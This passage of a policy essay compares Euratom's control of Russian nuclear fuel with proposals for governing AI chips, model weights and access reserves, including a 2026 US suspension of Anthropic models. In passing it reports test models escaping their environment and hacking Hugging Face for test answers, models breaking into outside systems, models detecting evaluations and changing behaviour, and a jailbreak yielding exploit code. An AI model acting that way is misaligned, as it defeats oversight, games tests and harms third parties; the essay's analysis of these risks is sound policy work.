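The war in Ukraine sped up this diversification. Nuclear Engineering International, citing the Agency's 2023 review, reported that almost all EU VVER operators had diversified their fuel contracts since 2022. Some were also stockpiling fresh fuel to last until alternative fuel was licensed. By the end of 2025, every EU VVER operator had a contract with a non-Russian supplier, according to World Nuclear News.

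The Supply Agency still describes reliance on a single design and supplier for VVER fuel as a "significant vulnerability". The reported contracts do not contradict this, because fuel assemblies must still be licensed and loaded into reactors after a contract is signed.

One of the alternatives would also leave the manufacturer dependent on Russia for the fuel's design. In July 2026 the Croatian newspaper Poslovni dnevnik reported, in *EU još nema sankcije za ruski nuklearni sektor*, that Germany had been obliged to approve the production of nuclear fuel under a Russian licence. The factory would be inside the EU, and copying a proven Russian assembly should be quicker than licensing a new one.

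### What Europe bought in 2024 and 2025

Russian deliveries to EU power companies increased at every stage in 2025. Most of the following figures come from the Supply Agency. The 2024 natural uranium figures come from *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*, by vaee, which summarises the Agency's report for that year.

| Stage | Russian supply, 2024 | Share, 2024 | Russian supply, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Change in volume |
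|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 2,185 t | 15.63% | 2,346 t | 15.98% | +7% |
| Conversion | 2,977 t | 22.37% | 3,233 t | 24.40% | +9% |
| Enrichment | 2,450 t of separative work | 23.55% | 2,735 t of separative work | 22.55% | +12% |

The increase in natural uranium followed a large fall. Russia had supplied 3,419 tonnes in 2023, or 23.45% of the total.

Russia's share of enrichment fell even though its volume rose, because companies bought 17% more enrichment in total. EU plants supplied a third more than in 2024, while deliveries from plants outside the EU and Russia fell by more than half. If total purchases had stayed at the 2024 level, Russia's 2,735 tonnes would have been 26% of them. The fall in Russia's share is therefore not good evidence that Europe is reducing its dependence on Russian enrichment. Once companies have filled their stocks and buy less, the share could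 rise again unless Russian deliveries also fall.

Stockpiling explains much of the extra demand. In 2025, companies bought 12,130 tonnes of separative work but loaded fuel that had taken only 9,112 tonnes to enrich. The difference, about 3,000 tonnes, is more than they bought from Russian enrichers. They also bought about 2,900 tonnes more natural uranium than went into that fuel, and this excess was also larger than Russia's supply. In principle, Europe could have refuelled its reactors that year without any new Russian enrichment if it had added nothing to its stocks. However, some companies with VVERs could not have done so, because the spare material belonged to other companies or was in the wrong form.

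At the end of 2025 the companies' stocks were equivalent to 42,522 tonnes of natural uranium, enough for about three and a half years at average needs of 11,835 tonnes a year. In 1999 the Agency recommended holding at least one year's needs. But the total includes uranium at every stage from ore concentrate to finished fuel, and some of it is outside the EU. Uranium that still needs enriching would be of little help in a shortage of enrichment. The length of time the stocks would last also varies widely between companies, although every company has enough for at least one refuelling.

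The EU imported €163.5 million of Russian enriched uranium from January to April 2026, compared with €20.7 million in the same months of 2025. In S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026), Tim Yeo, who chairs a pro-nuclear group, attributed the increase to nuclear fuel arriving in a few large consignments. April accounted for about 55% of the four-month total, and France took about 86% of that month's imports. France's April imports therefore made up almost half of the total, so the increase is not enough to establish a trend.

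Russia's share of enrichment in 2025 was still above the ceiling of slightly less than a fifth that the Agency set in the 1990s. The former Soviet republics supplied almost 47% of natural uranium, nearly twice the old limit on their share, though most of it came from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan.

### Why the EU has not banned Russian nuclear fuel

EU sanctions need the agreement of every member government, and a ban on Russian nuclear fuel would be risky for the five countries with VVERs. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, said in January 2023 that he would veto sanctions on nuclear energy. Hungary had also chosen Russia's Rosatom to build its next reactors. France had a commercial reason for caution because its companies trade with Rosatom.

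Governments also feared that Russia would respond by stopping deliveries before replacements were ready. The think tank Bruegel considers a sudden halt to Russian exports one of the main risks of continuing to buy from Rosatom, and suggests a clearer, phased strategy for ending imports. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, *Does record-breaking uranium imports from Russia reveal Europe's continued energy vulnerability?*, estimates that ending them would take five to seven years. Both are probably right that an overnight ban would be unwise, but the need for a gradual exit is a reason to set an end date, which the EU has not done for nuclear fuel.

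The Commission's roadmap of 6 May 2025 proposed ending Russian energy imports and promised two measures on nuclear fuel for the following month, according to World Nuclear News' *EU seeks to end all energy imports from Russia*. Trade measures would make Russian enriched uranium "economically less viable", and the Commission would restrict new Russian contracts that the Supply Agency co-signs. The Polish institute OSW, in *The European Commission's plan for abandoning Russian energy imports* (2025), understood the second measure as a ban on both new contracts and extensions of old ones.

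Neither measure had appeared by early December 2026. Commission spokesperson Anna-Kaisa Itkonen told the Russian newspaper Izvestia that work was continuing and declined to say more, according to Kunitsyna (2026) in the Russian state outlet Vesti. Izvestia attributed the delay to the European industry's excessive dependence on Russia. A Russian newspaper has an obvious interest in that explanation, though it fits the figures. The Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reported that the Commission had no timetable. It quoted Diego Solier, a member of the European Parliament who supports a ban with a transition period so that operators can test alternative fuel.

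The threat of a veto does not fully explain the delay, because the Commission probably does not need a unanimous vote to tell the Agency to enforce a ceiling on Russian material. The Euratom Treaty allows the Commission to give the Agency directives, and the KLE judgments allow the Agency to refuse contracts in order to diversify supply. A complete ban would be legally riskier, since the Agency has a duty to meet orders when it can, and a VVER operator might have no other fuel.

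The United States' ban on Russian enriched uranium took effect in August 2024, but the government can grant waivers to companies that have no alternative until the end of 2027, so the ban becomes complete in 2028. Russia was the leading source of American nuclear fuel imports in 2024, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. In 2025, American power companies still sent uranium equivalent to 2.4 million pounds of oxide to Russia for enrichment, out of a total of 32 million pounds, according to World Nuclear News.

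The American approach has done little so far to reduce purchases, but it gives investors a date when Russian competition will end. Congress has also provided billions of dollars for domestic enrichment. In Europe, Orano and Urenco are expanding without such a date. Urenco plans to add 2.5 million SWU of capacity, almost as much as the 2.7 million SWU the EU bought from Russia in 2025, but American customers will want some of it too.

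### Russia's fuel reserve in wartime

Nobody has asked for the uranium in the reserve at Angarsk, so the war has not directly tested the reserve. But the war has made the guarantee much harder to believe for any country on bad terms with Russia, which has promised to export the uranium but still holds it.

Ukraine is the clearest example. It was a shareholder in the enrichment centre at Angarsk, and it has a large fleet of VVERs. Russia invaded in 2022 and seized the country's biggest nuclear power station, at Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine might well have qualified for the reserve on paper, because a war is neither a technical nor a commercial reason for losing supply, but no Ukrainian government could have relied on getting it.

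Russia's commercial record partly supports the opposite view. Russia kept selling nuclear fuel to EU countries that were arming Ukraine, even as it cut their gas. But those countries are regular customers whose business Rosatom wants to keep, while a country drawing on the reserve might buy from it only once. Russia has also used uranium politically. In November 2024 it restricted exports of enriched uranium to the United States, except for shipments it chose to license.

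Even if Russia kept its promise, a buyer would have to arrange payment, shipping and insurance despite other countries' sanctions. Yeo mentions sanctions and logistics among the constraints on any large delivery from Rosatom. For most of Europe, the IAEA's own bank in Kazakhstan is more credible because Russia does not own the uranium, although deliveries might still have to cross Russia.

### The Agency or its members

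The case against the Agency is that it saw the danger of dependence on Russia early and had the legal power to act, yet Russia's share of enrichment was above the old ceiling a quarter of a century after the courts upheld the policy. The Agency's ceilings were informal and had many exceptions, so neither companies nor governments could easily hold it to them. A published limit would have been harder to relax whenever Russian uranium was cheap.

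The case for the Agency is stronger. It has 17 staff, according to the European Union, and no enrichment plants. It cannot refuse contracts for enrichment services or create emergency stocks. Governments, not the Agency, chose the VVERs, and several did so before they joined Euratom. Refusing a VVER operator the only fuel that fitted its reactor would have defeated the purpose of a supply agency.

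Most of the responsibility therefore lies with the Commission and the member governments, particularly since 2022. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would restrict the contracts the Agency signs, but it has yet to produce the measure. The Agency's own response has been modest. In June 2026 its advisory committee revived a working group on security of supply.

The dependence has not yet left European reactors without fuel. Power companies kept buying from Russia while building up stocks at their own expense. If the Commission wants to use the Agency's powers, it could start with a public ceiling on Russian enriched uranium that falls each year as new European plants open. The KLE judgments already provide most of the legal basis for such a ceiling, and lowering it gradually would give VVER operators time to license their new fuel.

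## 2023 to 2026: What could be owned or controlled in AI

Euratom and the fuel banks deal with a material that only specialised plants can make and that inspectors can weigh. Some AI company leaders want similar institutions for AI. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an agency on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the IAEA as an example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Such an agency would need something in AI to inspect, ration or own.

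Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on a large body of data. Specialised chips provide the computing power, known as compute. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. A public body could try to control the chips, the weights or particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

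### The comparison with uranium

Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because the two were too different. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the fullest early case for the comparison in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can measure computing power, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. They compared making chips to mining uranium, training to enrichment, and a model above some level of capability to highly enriched uranium.

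They added in a footnote that a chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre like an enrichment plant, because chips do the processing rather than being processed. Euratom owns enriched uranium, not centrifuges, so its closest counterpart in AI would own model weights. A body that owned chips would be more like the governments and companies that control Urenco's machines.

Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted in 2025, that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material. Each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because it sets the most concentrated steps in chipmaking against a broad list of nuclear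 equipment. Only a handful of companies sell uranium enrichment, so the two industries look more alike when their most concentrated steps are compared.

| Test | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce? | Yes | Yes, for now | Only until someone releases or steals them | No; developers can reach them by several routes |
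| Countable? | By weight | By serial number | Copies are hard to count | No agreed unit |
| Detectable? | Yes, by radiation and sampling | Large data centres are; single chips are not | Hardly | Only by tests, which can miss them |
| Easy to copy? | No | No | Yes | Often, once someone has the weights |
| Used up? | Mostly, in a reactor | No, but they go out of date | No | No |
| Separable from harmless uses? | Partly, by level of enrichment | Hardly | Hardly | Sometimes |

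### Chips

Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so a regulator could leave almost every computer alone. A registry of who owns these AI chips could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Counting chips is also simpler than accounting for uranium, because chips are whole objects, while some uranium sticks to the pipes it passes through. But a missing chip is harder to find, because it gives off no radiation that could be detected at a border.

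Power meters and satellite images can reveal the biggest training runs but not small ones. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would not stand out among ordinary industrial users. Belfield expected the largest run possible by 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, more than 30,000 times as much, which nobody could hide. Software that sorts computing jobs by type has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

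A more basic difference from uranium is that chips are not used up. Inspectors can track fuel as a reactor burns it and eventually stop accounting for it. A chip can train a harmless model one week and a dangerous one the next, and it looks the same afterwards. A registry would show who could carry out a large training run, but not what they had trained. Meters inside the chips could help by counting calculations, but Ansari found no working prototypes. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the metered chips to become widespread.

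Chips also go out of date, which makes control of their supply more powerful than control of uranium supply. European power companies can protect themselves by storing several years' worth of uranium. Belfield points out that AI companies cannot do the same with chips, because they need each new generation to stay competitive. A country cut off from new chips would fall behind in frontier AI, though it could keep using its old ones.

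How long this leverage will last is uncertain. Belfield thought smuggling was limited and rival chip industries were years or decades behind. AI Frontiers later pointed to reports of large-scale smuggling into China and expected Chinese companies to eventually catch up. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the concentration of chip-making stops being useful for control by about 2032, and in the optimistic one by about 2036. If meters took the full eight years to develop and spread, they would arrive too late in the pessimistic scenario.

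### Model weights

Model weights are the better match for enriched uranium because they are what training produces, but like A. Q. Khan's centrifuge drawings, they can be stolen by copying. The original stays in place, so a stocktaking would find nothing missing. Copied weights may even be more useful to a thief than the drawings were to Khan, who still had to build a plant. Sastry and colleagues note that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so someone with moderate expertise could use released weights without doing the training. They found no obvious nuclear parallel to this.

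Some developers publish their models' weights. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that nobody can recall weights after release, and that thousands of versions without their safety features already circulate. A public body that owned a published model would therefore be unable to confine it. Control is easier before release, because a developer can keep the weights on a few guarded machines. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make an unauthorised transfer somewhat easier to notice.

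Articles 24 to 27 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* provide for classifying sensitive research results and patents rather than owning them. If the Commission thinks that disclosing a result of the Community's own research could harm a member's defence interests, it applies a provisional secrecy grading. Members have three months to respond, and the highest grading that any of them requests then applies, unless the Council unanimously changes it. A state that asks for a patent application to be kept secret is responsible for compensating the applicant. Unreleased model weights would fit these rules better than the rules on ownership, although an AI company would have much more at stake than most patent applicants.

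*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a different kind of common control, in which a community shares a model under an open licence and also governs the data, compute and energy behind it. This could spread power over AI more widely, but it would not confine a dangerous model, because whoever grants an open licence gives up the right to exclude anyone.

### Dangerous capabilities

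Controlling particular capabilities would target the hazard directly. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that compute is a poor guide to military danger. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as a high-end Nvidia H200 chip. A registry of advanced chips would miss these systems. Gupta and Reddie would judge an AI system by the harm someone intends to do with it or the harm it can immediately cause, and would measure this with regularly updated tests.

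Nobody can measure an AI capability as reliably as an isotope. Rost (2026) explains in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and do not have to be as capable as the plant they are inspecting. Tests of an AI model can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites evidence that some models can detect when they are being tested, with up to 80% accuracy, and change their behaviour. Nor can anyone hold title to a capability, so it cannot be owned in common, though a government can regulate it by banning it or requiring a licence.

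### The missing significant quantity

The IAEA can plan its inspections around 8 kg of plutonium. AI regulators count the calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. The EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, and a US order that President Trump has since revoked set its threshold at 10²⁶.

FLOP are a good measure of the effort that goes into training an AI model, so they correspond to separative work, not to kilograms of enriched uranium. A fixed formula relates separative work to the amount of enriched uranium it produces, but the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find better methods. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many models that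 are no longer at the frontier and misses newer, more efficient ones.

Developers can also get round a threshold. They can train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold, a method called distillation. They can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies. Ansari describes a calculation that divides BLOOM's 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP into 58 jobs of 10²² each. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents.

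An unclear unit also causes political problems. In January 2025 the United States issued export rules that used training compute to decide which models to restrict. Within four months the new administration said it would withdraw them, and that December it approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of a settled definition of the harm, which let officials treat the threshold as negotiable. Competition between companies and countries would probably have led to some bargaining anyway, but a threshold clearly tied to danger would have been easier to defend.

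AI Frontiers also objects that AI has no natural threshold at which to apply controls. Even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The article accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls this unproven.

Supporters of compute controls have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Nuclear thresholds are also partly conventions. The IAEA's and the US Department of Energy's thresholds for plutonium differ by a factor of two, and uranium's properties don't change abruptly at 20% enrichment. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing AI thresholds at least once a year. They also suggest that compute controls may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does, which would give governments time to prepare defences. That aim is much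 more modest than keeping plutonium out of weapons permanently, and indefinite ownership is an odd way to achieve a delay.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It is useful, for example, to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good argument for studying Euratom, but it does not show that AI governance should copy it.

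### How a Euratom for AI might work

Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal to apply Euratom's form of ownership to AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements for lessons, including the IAEA and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not Euratom. CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a European plan for joint AI research, is named after a physics laboratory and bases its design on ARPA, an American agency that funds ambitious research.

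The published proposal closest to a Euratom for AI is probably Belfield's partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would buy advanced chips, perhaps as the only buyer, train the most powerful models and pass them to licensed organisations. Unlike Euratom, which leaves nuclear plants to its members, the partnership would do the dangerous work itself, as the authority proposed in 1946 would have done. Applying the Euratom Treaty to AI, as below, is therefore a thought experiment.

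Suppose a group of states gave a public agency ownership of all advanced AI chips on their territory and of the weights of every model trained above a threshold. Companies would keep possession of the chips and weights and could use them, subject to inspection.

#### Article 86: who owns what

Under Article 86, fissile material becomes Community property as soon as someone produces or imports it. A chip could become the agency's property in the same way when it left the factory or crossed the border. Euratom's accounting method would suit chips because the agency would need no money to acquire title, and the company would bear the loss as the chips rapidly fell in value.

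The definition of an advanced chip would need frequent updates. Under Article 90 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, the Council can adjust the ownership rules only by a unanimous vote. That procedure would be far too slow for AI, so a new treaty would have to let the agency itself change the definition.

The agency would own a model's weights from the end of the training run, much as the Community owns plutonium from the time it forms in a reactor. The agency would first have to know about the run. The states would probably also have to create a new kind of legal right, because the law usually protects information through copyright and trade secrets rather than as physical property. Even then, the agency's title would have little effect on a copy in a country that did not recognise it.

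#### Article 87: the right of use

The unlimited right of use in Article 87 is fairly safe for reactor fuel, because ordinary use takes place in a reactor under safeguards and gradually burns the uranium-235. Ordinary use of chips includes training a dangerous model, so an AI version of the right could not be unlimited. Companies would have to get permission for the largest training runs, and the agency would need a way to check what they were running.

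An agency that controlled model weights would have to ban unauthorised copying, which Euratom never had to do. A company would need several copies to serve its customers, so the agency would have to approve secure locations instead of counting a single stock. Euratom's inspectors compare real use with declared use, but this would be a weak test for a general-purpose model because its declared use might be almost anything.

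#### Article 52: control of supply

Article 52 could carry over to chips more easily, because it does not depend on ownership. The agency would have to sign every contract to supply advanced chips, and it could not favour one member's companies over another's. Because there are so few manufacturers, a large buyer would find it hard to bypass the agency. If a foreign government gave some members unrestricted access to chips and set quotas for others, the agency would face the same problem Euratom faced when the United States demanded control over shipments between Euratom members.

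Companies often rent chips from cloud providers instead of buying them. An AI agency that signed contracts for chips but not for rented compute would leave a gap like the one for enrichment services in Euratom's supply rules, and renting is even easier in the AI market.

For weights, the right of option would require a developer to offer a new model to the agency before offering it to anyone else. This would let the agency test the model before release, but it would not ration anything, since the developer would still have the model.

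#### Article 84: the defence exemption

Governments would almost certainly insist on exempting military AI, as France did with plutonium. The exemption would be even harder to police. When a state takes plutonium for weapons, the civil stock falls by the same amount, so inspectors at least know that something has left. An army could copy a model's weights without reducing the civil stock.

Chips raise a different problem because the same data centre could do civil work in the morning and military work in the afternoon. An exemption based on location or special processing, like Euratom's, would make sense only if the armed forces used separate data centres. Even a strict rule would leave out some of the uses that rival states fear most, because small military models would never come under the agency's control.

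### What title would add to a licence

Most of these powers do not require ownership. A government could require inspection, secure storage and approval of large training runs as conditions of a licence, and withdraw the licence from a company that broke them. Ansari lists licensing based on companies' own reports as a measure governments could introduce now.

Public ownership would help mainly when something unexpected happened to the licence-holder, such as bankruptcy or the theft of its chips. The public owner could then claim the chips from whoever had them, whereas a licence mostly binds the company that holds it. This advantage is uncertain, because the European court avoided the question of Community ownership when a bankruptcy raised it in the Brazilian uranium case. Ownership might also give the agency a stronger claim to take part in international negotiations, as it did for Euratom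 in 1978. These benefits apply to chips, but a successful claim to model weights might recover one copy and leave others in circulation.

Title would not help much against a government that seized a data centre on its own territory. When Britain left Euratom, the Community gave up its title to tonnes of plutonium that it had no means of removing. An AI agency would be in a slightly better position because the remaining members could refuse to replace the departing state's chips as they aged, though that leverage would come from controlling supply rather than from holding title.

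The agency could gain physical control through chips with a remote off-switch. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could misuse such controls to suppress competitors, and cites the researcher Lennart Heim's view that an off-switch could deter even allies from using the chips. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might make the switch less alarming. Still, Euratom's members accepted common ownership largely because they kept the material and could use it as they liked. They would probably have resisted common ownership if it had let Brussels turn off their reactors.

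## 2023 to 2026: Guaranteed access to AI in return for restraint

States might accept limits on the AI they build if they could rely on access to someone else's. In an AI version of the fuel bank, a state or company would agree not to build the most dangerous systems and receive guaranteed access to models or compute in return. This would demand more than the nuclear fuel banks, which do not require states to promise anything about enrichment. No such scheme appears to exist, but several proposals contain parts of one. In June 2026 the United States gave its allies a practical reason to want one.

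### What the proposals offer

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered an early version of this idea, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", as one of four possible institutions. Governments and companies would jointly develop or acquire advanced models and share them with countries that could not build their own. The precedents included the IAEA's fuel bank, the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, and Gavi, which helps supply vaccines to poorer countries.

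The comparison with the fuel bank is loose because a capable model, unlike low-enriched uranium, may be dangerous without further processing. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that this danger might stop the Collaborative from sharing its models widely. They also thought, more speculatively, that access could give states a reason to join a system of AI regulation.

Belfield's proposal ties access much more firmly to conduct, and the access is to chips instead of models. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the NPT, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The state could still allow large training runs, but it would have to know about them and assess their risks. One suggested check is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training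 run.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies build frontier models together. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, so other countries must either depend on foreign models or fall behind. The partners would pool chips, researchers and data, and each would have guaranteed access to the results. Pooling makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many countries share it.

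The sums are still large. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It projects that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, so the EU's commitments of more than €20 billion would buy roughly one. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less than the leaders. This is a fair argument that catching up once is possible, but they accept that keeping up would probably take much more money.

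Their partnership requires no restraint, because its members would be building frontier AI themselves. It is closer to Urenco than to a fuel bank.

In August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey defended the same idea on safety grounds in *Access is Not Safety*. The previous month, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Anthropic, another American developer, had found three cases in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. A country with guaranteed access to these models would have had no say in how the companies trained or contained them.

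This is a gap in any access scheme, but another frontier developer is also another place from which a model could escape, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not favour safety by default. They also rely on distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on one model, though nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the largest scale. Distributed training would make a partnership feasible, but it would also weaken chip controls, because Belfield's plan depends on training staying concentrated in a few huge sites.

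*The Open-Weight Paradox* favours releasing models widely, with safeguards built into the hardware and a multilateral body similar to the IAEA. It argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips and unmonitored models. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI processors, so a downloaded model is often the realistic option elsewhere. The paper cites an American case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips. The case shows that people evade restrictions, but not that open release would be safer, because open release would also give the models to people who would never have smuggled chips.

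| Proposal | What it offers | To whom | Condition | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | Use of advanced models | Countries that cannot build them | Unsettled; possibly joining a system of regulation | The partnership or its member companies |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Imports of advanced chips | States with certified regulation | Oversight of large training runs | The exporting states or the certifying agency |
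| Multinational partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Use of jointly built models | Members | Contributing money, chips, staff or data | Members that host the data centres; foreign chip suppliers |
| Supervised open release (*The Open-Weight Paradox*) | Models to download | Anyone, especially countries with few chips | Safeguards in the hardware | Nobody, for weights already downloaded |

### The American order of June 2026

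On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend against cyberattacks. A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would open this group, called Project Glasswing, to European organisations.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other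 models stayed available.

The department relied on a 2018 export-control law. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic would need a licence to send the models abroad or to transfer them between or within foreign countries. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that export specialists doubted that the law applied to models that customers use remotely and never receive.

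The government acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to lift the order.

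#### How allied governments reacted

Britain asked for an exemption over the weekend, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission accepted that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but warned that measures against them should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said Europe was "not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order*, 2026).

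The EU then had to negotiate with the White House rather than the company that made the models, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure. G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in France that week. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says they did not discuss the order.

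Many Europeans concluded that they needed their own models. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, and *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026) reported that liberals in the European Parliament wanted more investment in computing capacity. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that American policy was inconsistent, since a US government memo insisted that no supplier should be able to cut off the United States in this way.

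#### How access returned

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the US government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks.

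Mythos 5 took longer to reach Europe. Accounts differ on whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already had access to Mythos when the order came. Techzine reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September but did not have the newer version 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA also had an OpenAI model. A second supplier helps if one company fails or refuses, but gives little protection against the US government when both companies are American.

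The government also kept its influence over later releases. In August it reportedly completed a "voluntary" framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

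The order is stronger evidence that allies are vulnerable than that the United States is hostile to them, because it lasted 18 days, left older models running and cut off Americans too. When Congress threatened Euratom's uranium supply in 1978, it gave a month's notice, and power companies still had fuel in their reactors. Users of a hosted model have no such stock, so they have a stronger case for a reserve than most reactor operators do.

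### A worked design for an AI reserve

The design below is for a hypothetical reserve that a group of countries might set up to protect themselves against another order like this one. It uses features of the fuel banks where possible.

#### What it would hold

The reserve would need both model weights and chips to run them, since neither is useful without the other. Developers could deposit their weights in escrow with a neutral body, which would keep an encrypted copy and release it only under agreed conditions. The reserve would also need engineers and the developer's safety systems. Fable 5 relies partly on separate filters that screen requests, so a copy of its weights alone would be much closer to Mythos 5.

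The IAEA's bank raised about $150 million. That would buy less than 3% of the leading computing cluster of 2026, at the blueprint's projected price of $5.7 billion. This share of the cluster could run a frontier model for a limited number of users, but not train one. Anthropic said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the reserve would have to concentrate on users such as hospitals, electricity grids and cybersecurity agencies. If they requested more computing time than the reserve had, it could divide the time in proportion to their requests, as the Euratom Treaty requires for scarce uranium.

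Leaving the chips idle would be wasteful. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a fall in hardware costs of about 30% a year. At that rate, $150 million of computing power would cost about $25 million to replace after five years. The reserve should therefore rent out its chips and keep the right to take them back at a few hours' notice.

#### What would release it, and who would decide

Russia's fuel reserve opens when a country loses supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. An AI reserve with the same rule would have stayed closed in June, because the United States gave a technical reason, a flaw in the model's safeguards. If citing safety were enough to keep the reserve closed, every government that cut off access would cite it. But opening the reserve regardless of safety might release a model that the developer had been right to withdraw.

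As a compromise, the reserve could run the previous model while independent testers examined the alleged flaw. But Anthropic's older models stayed online in June, so this would not have restored anything users had lost. The reserve would be more useful if a country lost access to all its American models at once.

A director would decide under published rules, as the IAEA's Director General does, and would have to do so within hours. Deciding that quickly is realistic only if countries qualify in advance. They could register each year, accept inspections and pay a fee, which would also show how much they valued the guarantee.

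#### What users would promise

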